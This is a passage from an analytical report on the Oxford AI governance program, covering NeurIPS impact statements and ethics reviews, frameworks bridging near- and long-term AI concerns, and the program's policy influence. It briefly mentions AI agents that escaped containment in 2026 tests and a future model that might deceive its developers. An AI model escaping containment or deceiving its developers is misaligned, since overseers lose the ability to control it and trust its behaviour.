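The typical statement was one short paragraph. The mean length was 169 words, and about 10% of papers had no real statement, only a sentence saying that none was needed. Effort varied a great deal by subject:

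| Subject area | Papers with no real statement | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Encouragingly, three-quarters of the theorists wrote a statement, even though NeurIPS had told them they didn't have to. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some contributors had joined the paper mainly to do that analysis.

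Authors tended to focus on the positive. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. Counting synonyms is crude, as Ashurst and colleagues admit, because an author can praise a medical application without using any of these words. But Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements closely and also found authors who left out harms or mentioned them only briefly. In a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

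The statements mostly covered subjects from AI ethics. In the sample of 300, 24% discussed bias, 21% robustness, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labor. Across all the papers, "privacy" appeared 403 times and "safety" 202 times. Robustness and safety concern both fields, but none of the common themes was the kind of catastrophe Dafoe had put at the center of his agenda. The program had helped support an exercise in which engineers wrote mainly about present harms.

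Two of the Oxford group's fears came true, according to Ashurst and colleagues. Many statements were poor, and many were very short, which suggests that some authors treated ethics as trivial. Some authors were also unsure what the statement was for. They wrote about benefits only, about effects on their own technical field, or about whether other scientists could reproduce their results. Prunkl and colleagues had warned that NeurIPS had not explained the statement's purpose clearly enough.

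### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate section after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors instead had to fill in a checklist, which included a question about whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society. They could answer no without having their papers rejected for it. Any discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which the organizers raised from eight pages to nine.

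Most authors chose to write nothing. Liu and colleagues found a discussion of societal impact in 768 (32.9%) of the papers accepted in 2021, compared with about 90% the year before. They searched for set phrases and checked only a dozen of the papers that contained none, so they may have missed some discussions. In a sample of 231 discussions, 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in 2.2% the authors had carried one out. Others assigned the problem to future research, the method's users, or bad actors whom nobody could control.

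The ethics reviews lasted better than the statements. In 2020 reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organizers sent it to ethics advisers if its technical reviews were strong. Only 13 papers reached the advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that four were rejected and that seven had to have their impact section revised or problematic data removed. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone that year, which is hard to reconcile with the rejection of four papers that had strong technical reviews.

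Raji co-chaired the reviews in 2021. The number of ethics reviewers rose from 22 in 2020 (*The Ethics Board*, 2021) to 105, and every flagged paper now qualified for a review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as "educational, not prohibitive". Ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions. The organizers accepted eight on condition that the authors make changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

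Choosing the right papers to flag was the hardest part. As an experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The ethics reviewers were more consistent. Their figures imply that when two of them read the same paper, they agreed about three-quarters of the time on whether it had an ethical problem, compared with about half the time if they had guessed. In roughly a third of cases, neither saw a problem. Reviewers had flagged some of these papers simply because they didn't like them.

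NeurIPS kept expanding its ethics review. In 2021 Raji and Kate Crawford helped write the conference's ethics guidelines, although Crawford had co-written the 2016 article that Hoes and Gilardi identify as the source of the distraction argument. In 2023 the conference adopted a code of ethics and flagged 502 papers, or 3.77% of submissions, for ethics review (NeurIPS, 2023). ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for language-processing conferences, based its own checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. NeurIPS was still recruiting ethics reviewers in May 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026).

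### How ethics researchers judged it

Few ethics researchers objected to the principle. Jack Poulson, founder of the watchdog Tech Inquiry, saw "a lot of value even in getting people to think about these things", in an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Bengio and colleagues thought authors improved their papers because of the reviews, and Liu and colleagues found that authors who answered an ethics reviewer were always open to at least some of the suggestions. But authors answered only 31% of the reviews in 2021, and most papers rejected in that process never became public, so cooperative authors may be over-represented.

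The most common complaint was about timing. In *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), Michael Bernstein and colleagues called conference requirements worthwhile but said they came too late to change the choice of data or methods. They proposed that research institutions review projects near the start. Prunkl and colleagues had identified the same weakness. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Jessica Hullman, who worked on two of the studies of NeurIPS statements, suggested the simpler remedy of addressing ethics in the related-work section, which authors often write first. She doubted this would make much difference in many cases.

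The checklist has fared worse. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) describes it as long and tedious, and argues that such lists teach researchers to think of ethics as bureaucracy. Prunkl and colleagues had feared that the original rule would do the same. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, illustrates how little the checklist can demand. It answers no to the question of whether it discusses both positive and negative impacts, and explains that it mentions a benefit but no harms. NeurIPS tells its 2026 reviewers that such an answer is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

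This leniency is meant to encourage candor, because authors who expect punishment for admitting a risk will hide it. But NeurIPS never found a strong reward for candor to replace the punishment. Prizes and citations for good statements, which Prunkl and colleagues had suggested, would have been worth trying.

### Do near-term and long-term concerns connect?

Theoretical attempts to end the division began at Cambridge. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), a two-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called the split between two camps a mistake. One camp dealt with immediate problems such as privacy, algorithmic bias and the safety of systems close to deployment, and the other with less certain ones such as mass unemployment and superhuman AI that escapes human control.

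They argued that the rules and institutions people create for today's AI systems will shape what they can do about later ones, and that thinking ahead can reveal which of today's problems might grow. For example, if courts let banks use lending software that nobody can explain, it may be harder to insist on explanations from a more powerful system later.

This is true, but a funder who knows that two problems are connected still has to decide which one to fund.

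### Four distinctions instead of one

Prunkl wrote the next attempt with Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, so it joined an affiliate of the Oxford program to a Cambridge researcher. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they argued that people use the two labels inconsistently and run several disagreements together. They proposed four separate dimensions:

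- Capabilities: does the research concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects or effects much further in the future?
- Certainty: are the problems well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does it cover harms of every size or only the very largest?

Two projects show why this helps. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The other project, which Dafoe invites in his agenda, would be a study of whether surveillance technology could make a dictatorship permanent.

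| Dimension | Audit of face analysis software | Study of permanent dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | Current, or slightly better |
| Impacts | Immediate | Decades or more |
| Certainty | High, because errors can be counted | Low |
| Extremity | Any size | Only the largest |

The audit and the dictatorship study are both about existing technology, though most people would call the first near-term and the second long-term. Both teams would want to know how well the software works, who has bought it and what the police do with it, so they could share evidence even if they disagreed about everything else.

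The projects in the same table differ on three of the four dimensions. Such overlap is probably common, because very large disasters tend to be rare, distant and hard to predict. If so, a single label loses less information than Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest. They could have tested this by asking several readers to rate a few hundred papers on each dimension and checking how strongly the dimensions correlated.

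### Agreement on policies without agreement on reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas accepted that the disagreement might last. Maas had moved to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk after writing *Fragmentation and the Future* with a member of Dafoe's group. Stix was at Eindhoven University of Technology and had worked at the Leverhulme Centre. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), they borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. For instance, people can agree to protect an endangered species even if some value it for religious reasons and others want to keep an ecosystem stable.

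One AI policy researcher might want independent audits because hiring software discriminates, and another because a future model might deceive its developers. Stix and Maas proposed that such researchers cooperate on measures they both support, without having to agree on what matters most.

The NeurIPS rule worked in much this way, though its organizers never described it that way. A fairness researcher and someone worried about superintelligence could both support it, and each author could decide which consequences to discuss. The rule's vagueness made it easy to support but may also have weakened it, since many authors did not know what it was for. An agreement on audits could run into similar trouble once someone had to decide what the auditors should test first.

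### Were the proposals taken up?

By 2026 the practical collaboration had produced more lasting results than the theories. NeurIPS still has its checklist and ethics reviews, and researchers still use the program's analysis. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), a study of what happens to flagged papers when their authors resubmit them, cites the article by Prunkl and colleagues. The theories did not prevent the quarrel of 2023, in which participants argued about present and future risks much as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had described. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations still stay within one camp.

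Advances in the technology may have done more to bring the two fields together. The agents that escaped containment in tests in 2026 were existing systems, so researchers can now study loss of control without speculating about machines of the distant future. The two fields are now much closer on Prunkl and Whittlestone's first dimension.

Critics have questioned the idea of a bridge between the two groups. In a 2023 essay, *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*, Emily Bender rejected the assumption that they were halves of one field. Research on the harms of automated systems had its own history, and Bender thought that people who warned of rogue AI had largely ignored it. Dafoe's 2018 remark that scholarly attention to the AI revolution was negligible supports Bender's complaint, while Ashurst's work with Raji is a partial exception to the pattern Bender described. Loi and colleagues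 object to longtermists who give absolute priority to preventing extinction. Their objection is a problem for Stix and Maas too, because the agreement Stix and Maas propose lasts only while both sides think they are gaining from it.

The six authors also say little about power in their proposals. They all discuss how researchers should describe their priorities or work together, but none of the four dimensions concerns who owns AI systems, who pays for the research or who may refuse the technology. Placing the harms that Gebru and Torres fear on all four dimensions would still leave out their demand that engineers stop trying to build general-purpose AI.

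## How did policy practitioners use and judge the research?

Officials found the Oxford program's work most useful when it dealt with AI that already existed or soon would. A report on deliberate misuse reached politicians in London and Washington within months. A study of China's AI abilities got wide press coverage but seems to have done little to calm American fears, and a plan for sharing enormous future profits mainly interested an industry-backed nonprofit. The researchers and their employers also brought some of this work to officials directly, so the publications account for only part of its influence.

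### The Malicious Use report

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how criminals, terrorists and governments could use AI to do harm on purpose. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Seven of its 26 authors listed FHI as an affiliation, and others worked at Cambridge, OpenAI, a cybersecurity company and a defense think tank. GovAI says that it and FHI "incubated and largely prepared" the report.

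*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. It predicted that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. It also predicted new kinds of attack, and attacks that were better targeted and harder to trace.

An email fraudster can send one crude message to a million people, or study a single victim and write something convincing. With AI, the same fraudster could write a million convincing messages. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also warned of physical threats from swarms of small drones, and of political threats from automated surveillance, fake videos and personalized propaganda. It analyzed whether attackers or defenders would gain in the long run but did not settle the question.

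The report left out races between AI developers, although it called such threats "real, important, and urgent". It also mostly left out AI that outperforms people at everything. A reader could therefore accept the whole report without accepting the more speculative parts of Dafoe's agenda.

The report's four main recommendations were very general. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, AI researchers should take misuse seriously, the field should borrow good practices from areas such as computer security, and more kinds of people should join the discussion. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for Malicious AI* (2018) explains that these were meant to draw attention to areas that needed more study, rather than to propose specific policies. That made them easy to endorse, but it also makes their influence hard to trace, since a minister might consult a computer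 scientist without ever having heard of the report.

#### London

More than 50 news outlets covered the report, by GovAI's count. Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) passed the report's advice on to insurers. One author wrote in the journal JUnQ that the House of Lords committee on AI had featured the work in its own report. The same author said the team had since consulted several governments, companies and civil society groups about its recommendations.

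The Lords published their report in April 2018, only two months after *Malicious Use* came out. They had heard 22 sessions of oral testimony and received about 225 written submissions, so the Oxford report was one of many sources. They also had little interest in superintelligence. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) quotes their conclusion that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature", and complains that they dismissed a serious danger.

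The committee's chair, Lord Clement-Jones, defended this position when the House debated the report that November. According to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 19th November 2018* (2018), he said the committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk" and believed the risks could be avoided or reduced. Most of the recommendations he described were about data, skills, competition and ethics, and the committee saw no need for a new AI regulator. The committee could therefore use a report that FHI had helped to write without sharing FHI's view of the future.

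#### Washington

In 2018, a US House subcommittee led by Will Hurd, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, held hearings on AI. OpenAI, three of whose staff had co-written *Malicious Use*, testified there about the report's conclusion, according to the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. In *Rise of the Machines*, their paper on the hearings, Hurd and Kelly (2018) named malicious use as one of four challenges, alongside jobs, privacy and bias. They took their examples only from "narrow" AI, which performs specific tasks.

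This is fairly good evidence that the report's ideas reached lawmakers, though Hurd and Kelly could have heard about AI and hacking elsewhere. The magazine also attributes *Malicious Use* to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that employed only one of the 26 authors. A search of policy documents for Oxford's name would miss a mention like that.

#### Was it alarmist?

The authors invited the charge of alarmism to some extent. Cambridge's announcement was headed "Global AI experts sound the alarm", and in it Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the authors, called AI "a game changer". Clement-Jones's complaint about "lurid forecasts of doom and destruction", however, was about the media in general.

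The predictions about hacking, which covered the period to about 2023, now seem right about the direction and somewhat early about the timing. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI (2026) describes the security landscape as "beginning to shift", with increasingly notable cases of AI use in both cyberattack and cyberdefense.

### Ding and the fear of China

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published in March 2018, compared China's AI strategy with its earlier plans for science and technology and examined what AI development depends on, including hardware, data and talented scientists. Ding also built an index of countries' AI potential, on which China scored 17 and the United States 33. China was ahead only in access to data and was especially weak in computer chips.

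The index is a rough guide because it combines very different things in one number, so the result depends on how much weight each gets, and because it measures potential rather than performance. But the gap was large, and Ding argued that China's ambitions were serious and its abilities easy to overrate.

GovAI says that dozens of outlets, including the Washington Post and Bloomberg, cited the report, and that Ding was invited to lecture to a Washington policy audience at Georgetown University. He also wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article with Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner about the dangers of treating AI as a contest only one country can win.

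In Congress, Hurd and Kelly were more worried. They wrote that American leadership in AI was "no longer guaranteed", and they found it particularly concerning that an authoritarian country such as China or Russia might overtake the United States. They mainly recommended more federal spending on research and development.

The lawmakers' evidence included a National Science Board forecast that China's total spending on research and development, across all fields, would exceed that of the United States by the end of 2018. This forecast seems to be the basis for Roll Call's headline, *China Will Close Artificial Intelligence Gap by End of 2018, Lawmakers Warn* (2018), which is a much stronger claim. A country that catches up in one year's spending still has fewer laboratories, companies and experienced engineers than a rival that has spent more for decades.

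Ding's findings did not rule out Hurd and Kelly's recommendation, since a country with a large lead may still want to pay to keep it. But they gave little support to the fear that China was about to overtake the United States. People in Washington listened to Ding, but as far as the subcommittee's paper indicates, the findings did not change the mood there. GovAI wrote at the start of 2026 that people were still debating how American and Chinese AI companies compare.

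### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe, Dafoe and four colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. Under the clause, an AI company would promise to give away a substantial part of its profits for the benefit of humanity if those profits ever equaled a very large share of the world economy.

Suppose that the world economy produces $100 trillion a year. A company promises nothing from its first $100 billion of annual profit, 1% of any profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% of anything above that. (These rates are only an illustration.)

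| Annual profit | Company gives away | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $500 billion | $4 billion | 0.8% |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | about 10% |
| $10 trillion | $1.8 trillion | about 18% |

The proposal's timing is clever. If a company sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $2 trillion in some future year, its promise has an expected cost of about $200 million for that year, and the company gains goodwill immediately. After the company had earned the money, the same promise would cost a thousand times as much, and shareholders would resist it. A tax could raise similar sums, but the government collecting it would probably spend most of the money at home.

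The promise would be hard to enforce. A company could keep its reported profit low for years by spending everything on new data centers. A firm that earned 2% of world output could also afford to fight any lawsuit to enforce the promise. Somebody would still have to decide who received the money, the political question that a private promise was supposed to make easier.

In its report for 2020, GovAI says that the project "inspired" the launch of the Shared Prosperity Initiative at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups. The claim is plausible, because members of the Oxford group had sat on the Partnership's working groups since at least 2018, including one on labor and the economy. But GovAI is describing its own success, and inspiring an initiative doesn't show that the project persuaded anyone to sign. The Partnership's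 later guidelines on shared prosperity also took a different approach to spreading the benefits, one that dealt with AI's effects on jobs.

### R Street's case against global controls

The most detailed objection from a think tank came from the R Street Institute, which favors free markets and limited government. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) argued that a global AI regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work.

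He mainly criticized Bostrom, whom he credited with the most important work on AI as an existential risk and its possible global regulation. He did not attack Dafoe's program, and he cited *Malicious Use* as a source, including for the point that AI has both civilian and military uses.

On practical grounds, Thierer argues that governments cheat on treaties. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and immediately began a huge secret program, and South Africa and Iraq also ignored the treaty. Nuclear controls look more successful, since the world's stock of warheads fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000, but Thierer points out that nobody can say how much of the fall was due to treaties and how much to the enormous cost of the weapons. Software has no such cost to slow its spread. Governments were also investing heavily in computing power while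 campaigners were asking them to pause.

Thierer also thinks that measures against dangerous technologies could do more harm than the technologies themselves. Bostrom had discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to stop someone from building a catastrophic technology. Inspectors would have to watch all research in a field, because the science behind good and bad uses is largely the same. That would frighten scientists away from useful work and give governments a tool for repression. Thierer quotes another writer as saying that "global totalitarianism is its own existential risk".

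He prefers professional standards, informal agreements and constant communication between countries. He would still allow stricter rules in a few cases, such as killer robots and automated policing with face recognition.

Oxford's researchers agreed with much of this. Dafoe had listed totalitarianism among his four sources of catastrophe and asked how a powerful AI authority could avoid becoming its tool. Zaidi and Dafoe, in their history of nuclear negotiations, are as pessimistic as Thierer about agreement between rivals. Bostrom, as Thierer acknowledges, thought halting technology altogether was unrealistic and suggested only limited restrictions.

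The main disagreement is about whether anyone can control the computing power behind AI. Thierer calls digital code "quicksilver". GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a paper, partly by its own researchers, which argues that computing power differs from code and data because outsiders can detect it, measure it and restrict access to it. Very few companies also make the most advanced chips. If the paper is right, governments could watch a few large data centers and leave most scientists alone. The paper does not present this as a reply to Thierer, and it warns that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power.

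This answers Thierer only while the most dangerous systems need a lot of hardware. If the same abilities come to need much less hardware, the number of places to watch will grow until his objection applies again. GovAI researchers accepted much of this in another 2024 paper. They wrote that restricting AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that societies should also prepare to withstand misuse.

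Thierer's point about treaties is weaker. A treaty that some countries break can still restrain the others, and inspectors can make cheating slower and more expensive. His examples are good evidence against relying on promises alone, but few people at Oxford had proposed doing that.

### Did one network of funders shape policy?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the Oxford program's main funder, was paying for AI staff in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which covered the salaries of fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A month earlier, Politico's European edition had reported on people around Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, whose concerns were similar to Open Philanthropy's. Critics feared that a single group was drawing governments' attention to distant catastrophes and away from present harms.

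These articles were about the wider movement, although there was a link to Oxford. Horizon's director was Zwetsloot, who had worked with Dafoe.

Horizon said that its funders had no say in selecting or placing fellows. Its defenders could add that the offices badly needed people who understood the technology. The worry remains even if both points are true because, as at FHI, a funder doesn't need to instruct people who already agree with it. However, paying for staff is only evidence of access. To show that the money changed policy, a critic would need to find a decision that would have gone differently without it.

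GovAI's board shows how small this community is. After Ding and Ó hÉigeartaigh joined, three of its five members had written or co-written *Malicious Use* or *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. The third, Toner, worked at Open Philanthropy when *Malicious Use* came out.

In Britain the complaint about priorities soon had official support. In February 2024 a different House of Lords committee criticized the government's "disproportionate emphasis on AI safety", as Antoniou (2024) put it in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee wanted more attention to economic opportunities and to near-term risks to security and society. It also warned of a "real and growing" risk that a small number of large technology firms would capture the regulator, whereas Politico had written mainly about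 philanthropists.

The committee put the chance of an existential catastrophe above zero but did not expect one within three years. When the House debated the report, one peer objected that this was little comfort to anyone who expected to be alive after that, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

### What the successor claims now

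GovAI now claims much more influence on policy than it did when it was at Oxford. It says that in 2024 its researchers' work or expertise contributed to the first international report on AI safety, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and leading companies' safety frameworks. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in drafting the European code. Other staff gave the European Commission expert opinions on the scope of its AI law, and some worked temporarily inside the British government and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

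The program's spending almost doubled to $11.9 million in 2025, and its three-month fellowships attracted 18,000 applications. It says that about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. Jade Leung, an early member who co-wrote the Windfall Clause, was the British prime minister's AI adviser by late 2025. The program may well have influenced governments more through people like Leung than through anything it published.

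Official texts confirm some of this participation. The European code, published in July 2025, names Anderljung among its vice-chairs. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, thanks Robert Trager for "generous advice and support" with ITU's conference on AI governance. It lists him as GovAI's lead on international governance and as co-director of a separate Oxford institute, so his help can't be credited to GovAI alone.

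An acknowledgement or citation doesn't show that research changed a decision. Officials often choose a policy first and then look for respectable sources to support it. They may also cite a report for a fact and ignore its advice, or cite one whose author was at the meeting. A vice-chair helps write the text but has to accept what the other drafters, companies and governments want. Citations can also understate influence, because an idea can enter a law after policy documents have stopped citing its source.

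The European code would allow a better test, because the Commission released several drafts. A researcher could find specific requirements that GovAI had proposed in print, then check whether anyone else had proposed them earlier and whether they were added to the text afterwards. This test would not work for *Malicious Use*, because its main recommendations were too general to recognize in a law.

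## Did the program broaden or narrow what counts as AI governance?

Whether the Oxford program broadened or narrowed AI governance depends on the measure and the comparison. A field broadens when it takes in more actors, instruments (the tools for influencing AI, from professional norms to treaties), kinds of harm or academic disciplines, and narrows when it takes in fewer. The program could have broadened the range of actors while narrowing the range of harms. It looks broad compared with a debate about biased software, because it studied nuclear diplomacy and corporate profits, but narrow compared with decades of rules on data, copyright and online platforms.

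The program added actors, instruments and disciplines to what counts as AI governance. Its list of harms was lopsided, but the program probably contributed less than ChatGPT did to the later focus on a few leading developers.

### Definitions in use

Dafoe's 2018 definition centered the field on the "transition to advanced AI systems". It covers a wide range of subjects but treats most ordinary software as peripheral. Dafoe called the agenda "an introduction, not the introduction" and invited experts to write short reviews of neglected topics.

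A year later, Dafoe used a wider definition in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, the slides for a talk. He defined governance as the processes by which people make decisions and carry them out, and dropped the word "advanced". His list of near-term challenges included a category called "Politics of Algorithms", with privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability alongside safety and alignment. That covers much of AI ethics, but these were only headings, and none of the group's research in the slides was about fairness or accountability.

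In his 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe wanted the field to have an "expansive ambitious scope". He defined AI governance as the norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, together with the effort to make those norms and institutions good. He kept the 2018 definition as "one formulation". Inequality, which the agenda had not named among its four catastrophic risks, now appeared in the title of the first group of risks. He also wrote that the field should welcome people with different motives, and that talk of a conflict between AI ethics and AI safety was often misplaced.

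He proposed to join the two through "scalable governance", meaning solutions to pressing problems that will also help with extreme ones later. This principle is generous, but researchers who choose problems for their scalability may pass over some urgent ones. For example, a family whose benefits are wrongly stopped needs a quick appeal, whether or not the appeal helps anyone learn how to control a superintelligence.

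Scholars of law and regulation started from existing attempts to govern AI. *AI and Global Governance* (Veale, Matus and Gorwa, 2023) reviewed ethics councils, companies' rules for themselves, contracts and licenses, technical standards, international agreements, and national laws with effects abroad. For *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Michael Veale and Robert Gorwa.

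Dafoe's agenda hardly mentions licenses, but they are a tool of AI governance. A developer can release a model on condition that nobody uses it to discriminate or to police a border. Veale pointed out that only the owner of the rights can sue over a breach, so a migrant or a charity cannot. Standards are also hard to access. Veale put the price of one at $150 and expected the European Union's AI Act to rely on ten at once, so anyone who wanted to check a company's compliance might have to spend $1,500 just to read the rules.

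Dafoe discussed international agreements at length as a way out of a race, but the review gave them about three paragraphs because so little had happened. Dafoe worries mainly that the world will have too little governance, or that a tyrant will capture it. Veale and colleagues, by contrast, urge scholars to ask "Who benefits?" about every scheme, since a company can sign a voluntary code to keep legislators away. Gorwa gave the example of Microsoft, which endorsed a framework for responsible synthetic media shortly after what Gorwa considered an irresponsible launch of ChatGPT across its products.

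Mueller denies that AI is a separate thing to govern. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, he describes it as an outgrowth of a global digital ecosystem of devices, networks, data and software. He argues that officials would have to control data, chips, the internet, cloud services and software all at once to govern AI, so "AI governance" is "just digital governance". His later paper, *It's just distributed computing*, adds three short case studies of uses of machine learning on the internet that had already provoked the same public concerns.

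This is the broadest definition, but Mueller uses it to argue for caution about regulation. He says controls on a whole ecosystem would be expensive, would threaten free expression and competition, and might require an extraordinary concentration of power.

AI can be a useful category even though Mueller is right that the boundary between it and other computing is blurred. Matthijs Maas, a co-author of *Fragmentation and the Future*, defends vague terms such as AGI in *Concepts in advanced AI governance* (2023), observing that people make environmental policy despite disagreeing about what "the environment" includes. Some recent problems also fit Mueller's history poorly. Computer worms have escaped their authors' control since the 1980s, but an AI agent can work out new methods, while a worm can only try the ones its author gave it.

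Compliance departments take a more practical view of the field. *Key terms for AI governance* (2023), a glossary from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, lists accountability, AI audits and bias alongside artificial general intelligence.

### What the program added

Veale noticed that the ethics statements of companies and other bodies almost never dealt with power, competition or who would gain from AI. Dafoe's 2018 agenda covered all three, so it was broader than the statements on subjects that Veale thought people were neglecting. Dafoe described Google, Facebook and Amazon as near-monopolies and asked whether a few firms would capture most of the value from AI. He asked whether countries would compete to lower taxes on such companies, and whether a global tax system could prevent it. He also noted that countries without an AI industry feared exclusion from the most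 rewarding part of the world economy.

The program treated companies as political actors too. One project in the 2019 slides examined what influence the American government and AI companies had over each other. The program also studied computing power, because Dafoe wanted to know how a state or a company might restrict access to it and what the drawbacks would be. Other projects covered great-power rivalry and the sharing of future profits.

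Dafoe asked for help from an unusual range of people. He listed economic modelers, forecasters, historians of technology and neuroscientists for the technical questions, and scholars of ethics, psychology, public opinion, culture and religion for questions about values. The group's publications covered a narrower range, leaning toward political science, economics and law, but the mix was still wider than computer scientists and philosophers would have produced alone.

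Some of this had precedents. The United States already restricted exports of fast computers in the 1990s, and Maas reports that officials had to update the speed threshold six times within a decade as ordinary machines overtook it. Political scientists had also studied powerful corporations long before AI companies existed.

Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, show how far political scientists have since looked beyond governments. They distinguish three kinds of power: direct influence over a decision, an advantageous position, and the ability to shape what people want. They examine how states and companies could use AI to gain each kind in war and policing, in markets, and over people's rights. Amazon's Ring doorbells, for instance, can pick out "strangers", which may make crime seem more common and so increase public support for the police.

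Srivastava and Bullock criticize recent overviews of AI in world politics for focusing largely on states. Dafoe would have welcomed their subject, but their framework comes from the political theorist Steven Lukes, who set it out in 1974. Political scientists would therefore probably have started studying AI companies without Oxford's encouragement, though perhaps a few years later.

### What stayed at the edge

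People who think the field has become too narrow seldom direct that criticism at the Oxford program. In 2023 Veale objected to treating AI as a model that needs an international agency to look after it, "as if it's some nuclear weapon". He sees AI as a practice that changes organizations. Regulators who ask only whether a model is safe will write rules for products and miss what happens to a clinic, school or small business that comes to depend on a large company's software and pays that company a growing share of its income.

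This is a fair criticism of one part of Dafoe's agenda, the international monopoly on dangerous AI that he based on plans for atomic energy. It applies less well to the rest, because Dafoe wrote more about governments and firms than about models.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) objects on more technical grounds that policymakers focused on the largest models, under names such as "frontier" and "general purpose", without agreeing on how large a model had to be to count. It argues that a future model could be more capable than today's and still fall below a size threshold, and that a small model can match a large one in a specialized and possibly dangerous area. Some people inside the field have similar doubts. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post for effective altruists, observes that a lot of AI governance work concerns frontier AI and warns that the field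 should not be limited to it.

The gap is probably most serious in poorer countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) examines the AI institutes that governments have founded since 2024. Only Kenya's and Singapore's are in the Global South. The institutes have average budgets of about $10 million and a few dozen staff, and they monitor frontier models for biological and cyber risks, loss of control and election interference. None of their mandates covers software that allocates welfare, scores the risk to a child or helps a farmer get credit.

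However, governments have other ways to deal with such software. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) tracks which topics countries cover in their official AI frameworks. It records 306 new cases since its first edition, 203 of them in the Global South. But where a framework was active, the index found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the Global South. Only 39 of 135 countries had frameworks to protect workers, while 72 had frameworks on retraining them. AI governance has therefore become broader on paper, even though the new specialist institutes concentrate on a few models.

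Research on catastrophic risk can bring poorer countries into AI governance when they could help control dangerous AI. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that a Global South country's decisions will matter if, for example, it hosts important data centers or supplies the workers who rate a model's answers during training. These workers would matter as a point of control over dangerous AI, whereas Gorwa was interested in the same kind of workers because of their working conditions. Gorwa also cited Marie-Therese Png's "paradox of participation", in which organizers include people from the Global South in their discussions but leave the structure of power unchanged.

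There is also a case for a deliberately narrow focus. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends frontier AI as the main focus of short-term policy. Only a few firms build such systems, so a government can monitor them without greatly increasing its own staff and expertise. These firms also lead the industry, so their good practices matter most. These are good reasons for a small regulator to start with frontier AI, but they don't justify defining the whole field that way, because faulty welfare software also harms people.

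### Eleven topics compared

Comparing topics gives a rough test of both cases. In the table, "yes" means that a topic gets real attention and "partly" that it comes up briefly or indirectly. The reviews are those by Büthe and colleagues, Veale and colleagues, and Srivastava and Bullock, and a topic is marked "yes" if at least one of them gives it real attention. The last column shows what the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers, including any duties that do not yet apply.

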